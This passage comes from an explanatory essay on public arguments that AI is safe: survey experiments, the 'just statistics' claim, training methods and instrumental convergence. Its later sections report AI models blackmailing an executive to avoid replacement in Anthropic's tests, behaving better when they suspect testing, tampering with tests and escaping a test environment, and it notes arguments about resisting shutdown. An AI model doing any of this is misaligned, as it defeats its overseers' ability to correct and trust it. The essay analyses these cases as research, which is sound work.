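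Unlike the AI Impacts poll, the event let Soares reply to each objection. The same reader of the AI Impacts post had proposed printing a response after every counterargument, to try to cancel the effect of its "mere existence". But an hour with a practised speaker is very different from a few printed lines, so the contrast between the two results shows little about the effect of replies. A proper test would randomly assign people to receive a warning alone, a warning with a rebuttal, or a warning with a rebuttal and a reply.

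Earlier research on warnings is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 Americans and Dutch people a news article or video about extinction from AI. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. Georgiadis had no comparison group and did not measure how long the effect lasted. When she counted the people whose awareness increased, she also grouped those who lowered their estimate with those who kept it the same, so her count doesn't show whether the warning made anyone less worried. Asked to list three possible causes of extinction, over 90% of the people questioned in this research did not name AI or robots, and a new study would be unlikely to find an audience like that.

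Well-informed people who already worry about AI may be hard to reassure. In a 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk exchange arguments. The worried participants, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events, put it at 0.12%. The exchange did little to close the gap. But the institute had chosen these people because they disagreed, and many had thought about the question for years, so the result is weak evidence of how people new to the subject would react.

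### Optimistic messages

The largest experiment with a reassuring text was about jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about automation and AI, or no statement. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions. The figures below are percentage-point differences from the group that read no statement.

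| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses when giving reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Optimism had a smaller effect than pessimism. The balanced statement worked like a weak warning, the opposite of what AI Impacts found when it combined arguments and counterarguments. The Battiston experiment deserves more trust because it was far larger and used random assignment. However, its question was different, and its balanced statement presented good and bad outcomes as both possible, whereas the AI Impacts counterarguments were direct objections to the case for danger.

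Mentions of job losses are a closer measure of worry than wanting politicians to intervene, since an optimist may want the government to promote AI. Readers of the optimistic statement did become more favourable to tax credits for innovation. Each statement also ended with a promise of matching policies, so the effect of the reassurance can't be separated from the effect of the promise. People who began with negative views of AI reacted more to the optimistic statement than those who began with positive views. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to calm worried people, although the worried also had more room to change their views.

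Detecting effects this small takes a large sample. In the group that read nothing, 64% wanted intervention. A simple comparison would need about 5,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 2.6 percentage points from there. Testing six reassurance arguments against a control text would take about 38,000 people, which may be one reason nobody seems to have done it. Measuring opinions on a finer scale, and also before people read the text, would reduce that number.

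The AI industry has spent money promoting optimism about AI. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund with close ties to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, is promoting AI's economic benefits to voters. Campaigns like this usually test their messages but have little reason to publish the results.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed American voters quotations about AI without naming the speakers. The investor Marc Andreessen's statement that AI was "far from a risk that we should fear" and that developing it was a moral obligation divided voters, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. For a milder statement about faster scientific progress by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. But 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders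 of AI must cultivate moral discernment. These results don't show whether the quotations changed anyone's view. Andreessen's quotation also makes several claims, so some people who rejected it may have objected to the moral obligation rather than to the claim about risk.

Optimistic arguments did worse in focus groups. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions with dials. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes the "techno-optimistic" script as full of weak arguments. Listeners did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem. But Engagious seems to have been looking for a message in favour of safety rules, and it may not have presented the strongest case for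 optimism. The study also did not use random assignment.

These messages mostly advertise AI's benefits rather than deny that it is dangerous. Even if they were very effective, that would be weak evidence about whether arguments such as "we can switch it off" or "it's only statistics" calm people.

### Reassurance from a chatbot

Many people could now ask an AI about their worries. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which language models such as GPT-4 were much more optimistic than people about the creation of human-level AI. The researchers suggest that this could slowly shift public opinion, but the difference alone doesn't show that the models make people more optimistic. Models newer than GPT-4 may also answer differently.

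Chatbots can change people's minds on other subjects. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed in, and their belief fell by about 11 or 12 points. It fell about as much when the researchers told the AI to supply facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade, and when they made its replies about half as long. Only the version without facts clearly differed from the standard one, which suggests that evidence caused much of the fall.

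It is doubtful that this would carry over to AI risk. Conspiracy theories often include claims about past events that facts can contradict, while the case for concern about AI is largely a forecast on which experts disagree. An accurate chatbot would also have to mention cases of AI systems misbehaving, which could make people more worried. Some people would also reasonably distrust an AI that told them AI was safe. No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether a chatbot can reduce people's worry about AI.

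### Why might reassurance work?

The AI Impacts poll weakly supports the idea that a rebuttal calms people merely by being there. Someone might see that a reply exists and assume that experts have dealt with the problem, without checking whether the reply is any good. This can be reasonable for a person who knows little about the subject, because a serious objection suggests that the matter is in dispute. But the counterarguments may also have worked because people found them convincing. To separate these explanations, a researcher could attach a strong rebuttal to some copies of a warning and an irrelevant one to others. If both had the same effect, the rebuttal's content would hardly matter.

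Another possible explanation is wishful thinking, but none of these studies measured how much people wanted AI to be safe. If wishful thinking were strong and general, people should readily believe good news about AI. Yet Engagious's listeners doubted most of it, and 71% of the voters Toscano and Stone surveyed saw AI as "concerning" or "a big threat". People could still think wishfully about some claims and not others, for example by doubting the promised cures but believing that nobody will die.

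*From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes that people avoid the subject because it reminds them of death. The idea comes from terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. The supporting research concerns other topics, such as conversations about cancer care. Philip Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI by repeatedly asking 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling of four. Participants found messages about jobs and children the most compelling and those about existential risk the least.

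That ranking fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, although they are also about death on a huge scale. The survey measured which messages people preferred, and the AI Impacts decoy shows that preferences can reveal little about changes in belief. Avoidance also fits poorly with the experiments on warnings, where people who read or heard about catastrophe usually became more concerned. It may better explain why concerned people don't act.

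The same paper suggests that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and most people guess far too low. This could make "it's too far off" more appealing, but it has no obvious connection to "we can switch it off". The bias also leads people to misjudge AI only if AI progress is exponential. Another idea is that people have a limited supply of worry and use it up on present problems. There is some evidence against this. In an experiment with over 10,000 people, reported by Neuroscience News, reading about future AI catastrophes did not reduce concern about present harms.

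Or the danger may feel remote. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested this with two other long-term risks, one about science funding and one about satellites. Personalised AI simulations made the risks feel closer than an expert's written scenario did, by a little under 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). The results also suggest that closeness changes attitudes more when people have not yet made up their minds. Making AI risks feel closer might therefore change attitudes less now than it would have a few years ago.

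Engagious found something similar with AI itself. Its first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, and conservatives were not convinced. The second script replaced them with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Most listeners had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer struck them as far-fetched. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not fully explain the different response. If it does, the argument "that only happens in films" will become less persuasive with each such incident that people hear about. But the first groups had supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so calming people may not make them less willing to regulate AI.

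## Is AI "just statistics"?

People who call AI "just statistics" usually have language models in mind. Spelled out, their argument has three premises:

1. Language models only predict text from statistical patterns.
2. Whatever only predicts text cannot understand or plan.
3. Whatever cannot understand or plan cannot be dangerous.

The argument is valid, although its conclusion covers only language models. However, its first premise describes only part of how developers now train these models. The other two premises are hard to accept together, because "understand" has to mean something different in each.

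### What the "stochastic parrots" paper claimed

The best-known source of the argument is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of building ever larger language models ("stochastic" means involving chance). In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning. They argued that language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that the models had no access to the meanings because they trained on forms alone. In their view, the output seems to make sense because readers automatically imagine someone behind the words who is trying to tell them something. They also cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding, and argued that the models had been relying on those clues.

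But Bender and colleagues thought language models were dangerous partly because they produced fluent text without understanding it. People would trust the text, and nobody would be accountable for it. One of their examples was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Facebook greeting, "good morning", into "attack them". Another was research on how extremists could use GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to fill recruitment forums with apparent supporters. According to *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, many of the harms described in the paper had already occurred.

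The popular version of the argument repeats the parrot metaphor but leaves out the paper's warning. TIME's *Margaret Mitchell*, a profile of one of the paper's authors, mentions social inequality but describes the technology simply as "high-powered autocomplete tools". An article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM argues that models are less likely to produce new ideas because they build sentences one word at a time. Mitchell has since narrowed what the phrase covers. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that she distinguishes language models from the AI systems built around them, and does not count those systems as stochastic parrots.

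The paper's examples already count against the third premise. Viruses cannot understand or plan, yet pandemics have killed millions of people, so even the weaker premise that "whatever cannot understand or plan cannot cause a catastrophe" is false. How dangerous a language model is depends on what it can do, which depends on how developers train it.

### The first stage of training

Developers start with a huge collection of text, including books, websites and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 receives as "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model is an enormous formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). The parameters start out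 random, so the model's first predictions are useless.

The model then receives the beginning of a passage, such as "Do not miss our", and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Bouscarrat (2021), in *Breaking news in NLP*, uses a similar fill-in-the-blank sentence, where "session" gets 3%, "sale" gets 2.5% and "webinar" gets 1%. Suppose the model produces those figures and the real passage continues with "sale". The training software calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

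−ln(0.025) ≈ 3.69

The software then changes the parameters slightly, in whatever direction would have made the penalty smaller. If the probability of "sale" rises to 3%, the penalty falls to about 3.51. One change barely improves the model, but the software repeats this over a vast amount of text. The largest version of Llama 2, a model released in 2023, was trained on two trillion tokens. To write, the finished model picks a token using its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

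At this stage, "it predicts text from statistical patterns" is accurate but very vague about what the model has to learn. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. A model might fail to learn arithmetic or logic from such examples, but nothing about the training objective prevents it from learning them. However, *Language and Thought* (2025) treats only some next-token prediction as inference, and finishing "happy birthday to" hardly requires any.

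There is also direct evidence that learning to predict text can give a model more than a record of which words go together. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers found patterns inside models that represented facts about the world the text described. When the researchers altered those patterns, the models' predictions changed to match. These findings are hard to reconcile with the 2021 claim that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world".

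### The second stage

Developers now usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which they give the model tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. For example, if the model makes eight attempts at a program and two pass, the training software changes the parameters to make the choices in those two attempts more likely and the choices in the other six less likely. It repeats this with a great many other tasks. Where no automatic check exists, developers can use ratings from people or another model.

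The model still produces a probability for each possible next token, so in one sense it is still "predicting". After the first stage, a high probability means that the token is a likely continuation of this sort of text, but after the second, it also reflects whether the token tends to lead to success. For example, a model that learned chess only from amateurs' games would suggest the move an amateur would probably play. If developers then rewarded it for winning, its suggestions would shift towards moves that win, perhaps including some that no amateur in the collection had tried.

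The reward often comes only at the end of a long attempt, so training strengthens early choices that lead to success later, such as breaking a problem into parts or checking a result before using it. This is at least a large part of what people mean by planning. The second stage may mostly bring out abilities that the model had already learned from text, but developers have still selected the model for achieving goals, which the description "only predicts text" omits.

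This weakens what may be the most reassuring thing about a pure text predictor. Its training never rewards it for changing anything in the world, so there is less reason to expect it to pursue goals of its own. Rewarding success brings back the problem of the boat-racing agent that collected points without finishing the race, because a model rewarded whenever its program passes the tests may learn to tamper with the tests. And when the model is part of an AI agent, some of the text it writes is commands that other software carries out, such as a command that deletes a file.

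### Judging a system by its parts

Pointing out that the whole process is only arithmetic isn't enough to defend the second premise. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system lacks an ability because its workings have a simpler, less impressive description. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, and it can still produce harmony. Brains are collections of cells sending signals, so anyone who thinks that "just matrix multiplication" rules out reasoning needs to explain why "just cells firing" doesn't.

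*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) illustrates the point with a simple thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the temperature changes. The bending strip explains how the thermostat works, but knowing this does not make the thermostat's response to temperature any less real or regular.

Sometimes a description of the parts does reveal a limit. Some early language software represented each word as a list of numbers and each sentence as the average of its words' lists. An average ignores order, so this method treats "a law book" and "a book law" as identical, as Millière and Buckner note. This limit follows from the design alone. The second premise would need a similar argument showing that no next-token predictor could plan or understand, and "it's just statistics" doesn't provide one.

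The description is also too general to be much use for forecasting. It fits GPT-3 and the strongest models of 2026 equally well, although their abilities are very different. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly complain that people apply these explanations after the fact to any output. They accept, however, that training can sometimes explain away an impressive behaviour. For example, a model trained on millions of human descriptions of feelings can produce similar ones without feeling anything.

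### The test from mathematics

If language models could only recombine what people had already written, they should be of little use in finding a new proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as one counts higher. A known formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis tightly limits how far the true count can stray from that estimate.

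The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checkers had to settle whether the formal statement matched the real hypothesis, whether the code ran through the checker and proved that statement, and whether it exploited a bug in Lean. The Lean community certified the proof the next day and announced "full confidence" that it is correct (Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his blog post "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis".

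This is strong evidence against the idea that such models only retrieve answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now nicknamed "Blockhead", that conversed by looking up replies its makers had stored in advance. Millière and Buckner take seriously the worry that language models are Blockheads, because networks of this kind can memorise a great deal. But no one had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to store. Lookup also can't explain much of what a model does, because there are too many possible sequences of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible sequences of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones for a model to have seen more than a tiny fraction of them.

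It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. A sceptic could therefore say that Alpöge did the planning, but that explanation works less well for the 377 results that OpenAI released in October. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of Quanta Magazine's account.

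Another reason for caution is that mathematics suits these systems unusually well. Lean rejects every faulty step, so a model can fail thousands of times and people need to keep only the attempt that works. Few other tasks have a checker this good, and nobody can test a business strategy or a plan for seizing power this way. But the checker explains only part of the achievement, because it accepts or rejects arguments that the model still has to produce.

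Whether this shows that Claude understands mathematics depends on what "understand" means. If it means having an inner grasp or experience of meaning, as a person does, then language models may well lack understanding. But in that case a system without understanding helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it is no longer clear why such a system couldn't also do something dangerous. If it means being able to do the things that require understanding in people, then a lack of it would be reassuring, but the mathematics is evidence that models have a good deal of it. The argument needs one meaning that makes both its second and third premises true, and neither of these does.

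### What sceptics can still say

Scepticism about how well language models reason is a much stronger position than the slogan that AI is "just statistics". *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) treats a model as a rule that turns a limited stretch of text into probabilities for the next token. On this view, output that looks like reasoning reflects learned regularities rather than built-in rules of logic, so the model's conclusions are not guaranteed to be consistent with one another.

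*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports that models routinely break elementary rules of probability when they answer related questions. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 55%. By its own figures, it should pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 55 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.15 together and exactly one will pay out, so the model loses 15 cents whatever the weather. Bookmakers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and the paper proposes measuring a model's understanding by how easily someone could exploit it in this way. It also notes that no one knows a generally fast method for achieving perfect consistency, so any system with limited time, including a person, can have understanding only to a degree.

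Errors also build up over long tasks, and the paper cites findings that models' stated confidence doesn't reflect this. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never checks its work, it completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 99.9% accuracy per step, that rises to about 90%.

Some of language models' failures look like evidence that they merely copy. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon then refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models kept giving this answer even to versions in which the mother had died in the crash. They compare this to a student who does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, which suggests that the student memorised the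 answers.

But they add that people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. We don't conclude from this that they can't reason. Models also struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", but that was because they received the word as a few chunks rather than as separate letters, which is closer to a problem of perception than of reasoning. Each failure therefore needs its own explanation, and in some cases memorisation will be the right one.

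The evidence of uneven ability supports some caution about the capability link in the case for concern. Advanced AI has to match skilled people across most intellectual work, and a system's success in mathematics doesn't establish that it can. A system that contradicts itself and loses track of long tasks would also be bad at long-term scheming. How long these weaknesses will last depends on the rate of progress. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that language models are harmless, or that they can't plan at all. A system with no guarantee of consistency can still be right most of the time. An agent that is brilliant at one thing and careless at another may be more dangerous because of that unevenness, if people come to trust it with both.

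### Does calling AI a machine calm people?

Experiments so far suggest that describing AI as a machine does little by itself to change what people think it can do. Hou and colleagues, whose study also included the articles about severe dangers, gave most of their 815 participants seven or eight pages of neutral explanation. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The rest read similar pairs of texts about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products.

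Hou and colleagues tested whether machine-like wording made readers less worried about losing control of AI, for example by asking about the statement that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. When they combined the results for both technologies, they found evidence that the wording had little or no effect on the answers. For the language-model texts alone, the result was inconclusive.

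The 97 people who read about severe dangers became less confident that testing can make AI safe and less positive about AI's effect on society. The data on social impact were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't. For safety testing, the ratio was about 37. The testing result is also less certain because participants answered different questions before and after reading, and the later questions may themselves have drawn more doubtful answers. It was unclear whether the articles made people more worried about losing control of AI.

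For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 Americans in November 2024 to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

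The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 across the other three groups. The machine video did not lower it. Ratings for emotional capacities were already too close to the bottom of the scale to fall much, but ratings for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, had room to fall, averaging about 4.5 in the groups that didn't see the companion video. A likely explanation is that most people already think of language models as machines, so the machine video told them little new. The same pattern appeared in a second study of 604 people in August 2025.

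Yet the machine video did make people feel better about language models. Its viewers rated their overall feelings at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 among people who watched no video. So a mechanical explanation may make people more comfortable with language models without changing their beliefs about what the models can do, perhaps because the technology seems less mysterious. However, Chen and colleagues didn't ask about catastrophes, and someone can like today's chatbots and still fear future ones.

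In the second study, participants also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta, whose explanations sometimes contradicted themselves. When an explanation contradicted itself, people who had seen the machine video gave the same answer as Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. Thinking of the model as a machine seems to have made them a little more alert to its mistakes, which is closer to what Bender and colleagues wanted from their readers than to reassurance.

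## Is an AI without feelings or desires harmless?

People who accept that AI can reason may still ask why a machine would turn against anyone. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued that fear of this confuses intelligence with motivation. He defined intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, which is different from wanting something. Evolution made humans both clever and competitive, he argued, but a machine that people design need not be both. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, similarly argued that because AI never had to evolve, it lacks the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another.

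Their argument has two premises:

1. AI has no feelings, and no drives of the kind that evolution gave animals.
2. A system without such feelings or drives has no reason to act against people.

The first premise may well be true, though philosophers disagree about whether an AI could be conscious. The second is the weak one.

Other people are calm because they expect a very intelligent system to be good. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that if people built a superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values" (quoted by Swoboda and colleagues). Her example of such a value was that killing all humans is wrong.

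This is hard to combine with Pinker's argument. If intelligence brings no desires, and therefore no desire to dominate, then it doesn't bring kindness either.

### Goals without feelings

The chess program Stockfish beats every human player and presumably feels nothing. It gives each position a score, looks many moves ahead and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. If its opponent attacks its queen, it usually moves the queen to safety, because positions without a queen score worse. Its lack of any desire to win doesn't make it easier to beat.

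A system can work against someone's interests without feeling anything. The chess engine Stockfish is harmless because its goal concerns only the board and it can only make chess moves. An AI agent that handles a company's email and payments has goals that concern the outside world, and it can take actions that affect it.

Goal-directedness comes in degrees. Grace describes a range that runs from an ordinary thermostat, through one that also controls the windows, to a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. She notes that no real system is a perfect maximiser, because finding the best possible action takes too much computation. She also imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to do it.

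This suggests a better version of Pinker's argument: AI might do a lot of useful work without pursuing any goal very hard. Whether that happens depends on how developers build and train the systems, and the absence of feelings doesn't guarantee it.

LeCun and Zador are probably right that a machine wouldn't develop an ape's interest in rank on its own. But it may seek control for another reason that doesn't depend on evolution.

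### Would almost any goal lead to power-seeking?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, break into other computers and copy itself. It couldn't win games while switched off, and extra computing power would help it find better moves. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since it would win less often if it no longer aimed to win at chess.

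The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this reasoning in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he named the thesis of instrumental convergence. The useful means he lists include surviving, keeping one's goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and gaining resources. Goals that look compatible can therefore conflict. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if each project could fail for lack of energy, the two people have a reason to fight over energy.

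Thorstad objects that Bostrom's definition conflates two claims, that power would help with many goals and that agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe depends on a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

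Several researchers have tried to prove something like this mathematically. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, compares how many possible goals favour each choice. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in any of four other states. If each of the five states is equally likely to be its favourite, staying on is the better choice in four cases out of five. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind, and conjectured that agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

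Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown option with a large network of harmless states. An agent that enters does things like counting sheep and can never return. If Dreamland has 20 states and staying on still offers four, then by the same counting, 20 of the 24 possible favourites, or about 83%, lie in Dreamland. Designers would then have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. A sensible agent would presumably notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike, but if so, the number of states is not a good guide to what agents do.

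Developers also don't pick an AI's goals at random. Training might never produce most of the goals that favour staying on, yet easily produce one of the few that favour shutdown. The reverse is also possible, so the proof supports few conclusions about real systems without evidence about training.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that a rational agent's desires are random, and asked what the agent would tend to do. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and make choices that allow more choices later. He did not find the other tendencies on Bostrom's list, such as a general tendency to acquire resources. Following Gallow, Thorstad added that disempowering humanity could even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

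In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a position between Bostrom and these critics. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, controlling a newspaper might give an agent more power than controlling a shipping line if its goals involve persuading people, but less if they involve moving goods.

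Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since control over almost everything would serve almost any goal. So the idea may be of little use for predicting how today's agents behave and still be a serious concern about much more powerful ones.

The critics' objections do not show that an AI without desires is harmless, though they do weaken the argument that an AI with an odd goal would seize power over everyone. Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because he cares about other things, including other people. A system that had a goal and cared about nothing else would lack that restraint, so an absence of feeling could make it more dangerous.

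### Does intelligence bring kindness?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the program will search just as well as before but choose moves that lead to defeat. A faster computer would make it better at losing without changing its goal.

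The thesis concerns what is possible. It doesn't imply that kind and cruel systems are equally likely or that developers choose goals blindly, so someone can accept it and still expect the AI systems people build to be kind.

Swoboda and colleagues name Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as rare academic critics of the case for existential risk from AI. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people predict that AI will outgrow human control, they mean general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having. When they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving a given goal. The argument is invalid if the meaning changes partway through, and Müller and Cannon think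 at least one premise is false if it doesn't.

An AI that could outwit all of humanity could presumably also consider whether its goal was worth pursuing, but it wouldn't necessarily give the goal up. A smoker who thinks about smoking may quit because she cares about her health. An AI would also need something to judge its goal by, and if it had only the goal itself, it would probably approve. Some philosophers, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, hold that reason alone can move any rational being to act morally. If they are right, the kindness argument is much stronger, but philosophers have argued about this for centuries and it would be rash to rely on it.

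Instrumental intelligence might also be enough for an AI to escape human control, since predicting what people will do and persuading them are both means to a goal. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or misused instrumental AI could do very significant damage. They object to one argument for existential risk, and their paper gives little reason to expect such an AI to be kind.

People often understand a value without acting on it. A good con artist knows what honesty is and what makes people trust someone, and uses that knowledge to rob them. Mitchell therefore needs to give some reason to think that a superintelligent system would care about human values as well as understand them.

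### The case for hope about language models

Older warnings often featured an AI that took its instructions too literally. Swoboda and colleagues recall King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours, because that was the quickest way to run the medical trials.

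Thorstad tested this plan on GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave the obvious moral reasons. Language models learn from an enormous record of what people want, fear and forbid, so developers can refer to human values that the model has already learned about instead of writing them down as a formula. This is a real improvement on the situation in Midas stories.

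Broad training should also reduce another kind of mistake. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys, but in new environments with plenty of keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that any current language model can explain why this is a mistake. He also argues that no known failure of this kind is nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe.

However, Thorstad's question to GPT-4o tested what the model knew and how it answered in conversation. A system whose only goal was to give approved answers would have written the same reply. To find out whether a model acts on what it knows, researchers have to give it a task in which it can do better by acting badly.

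### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic ran a test of this kind for *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), giving 16 language models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model was supposed to promote American industry. It read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

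Some models resorted to blackmail even after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical, so a failure to learn the rule doesn't explain their behavior. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, the models did not resort to blackmail. Direct instructions against such behavior made it less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

Critics reasonably called the scenario contrived. The researchers had deliberately blocked milder options and placed the affair right next to the threat, so a model might have treated the scenario as a story in which blackmail was the expected next step. Anthropic acknowledged this problem and said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compared research on AI scheming to the 1970s experiments on ape language, which relied too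 much on striking anecdotes. The 96% figure is not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone.

If the models were only playing along with a story, though, they should have misbehaved most when they thought the situation was fictional. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to say whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This doesn't fully answer the critics, because the belief a model states may not have driven its behaviour.

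Later models did far better. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever misbehaved in such scenarios. But the model often recognised that they were artificial, and in some cases it behaved worse when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested. Better training probably explains part of the improvement, but researchers still needed tests that models would not easily recognise.

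### Following the grader

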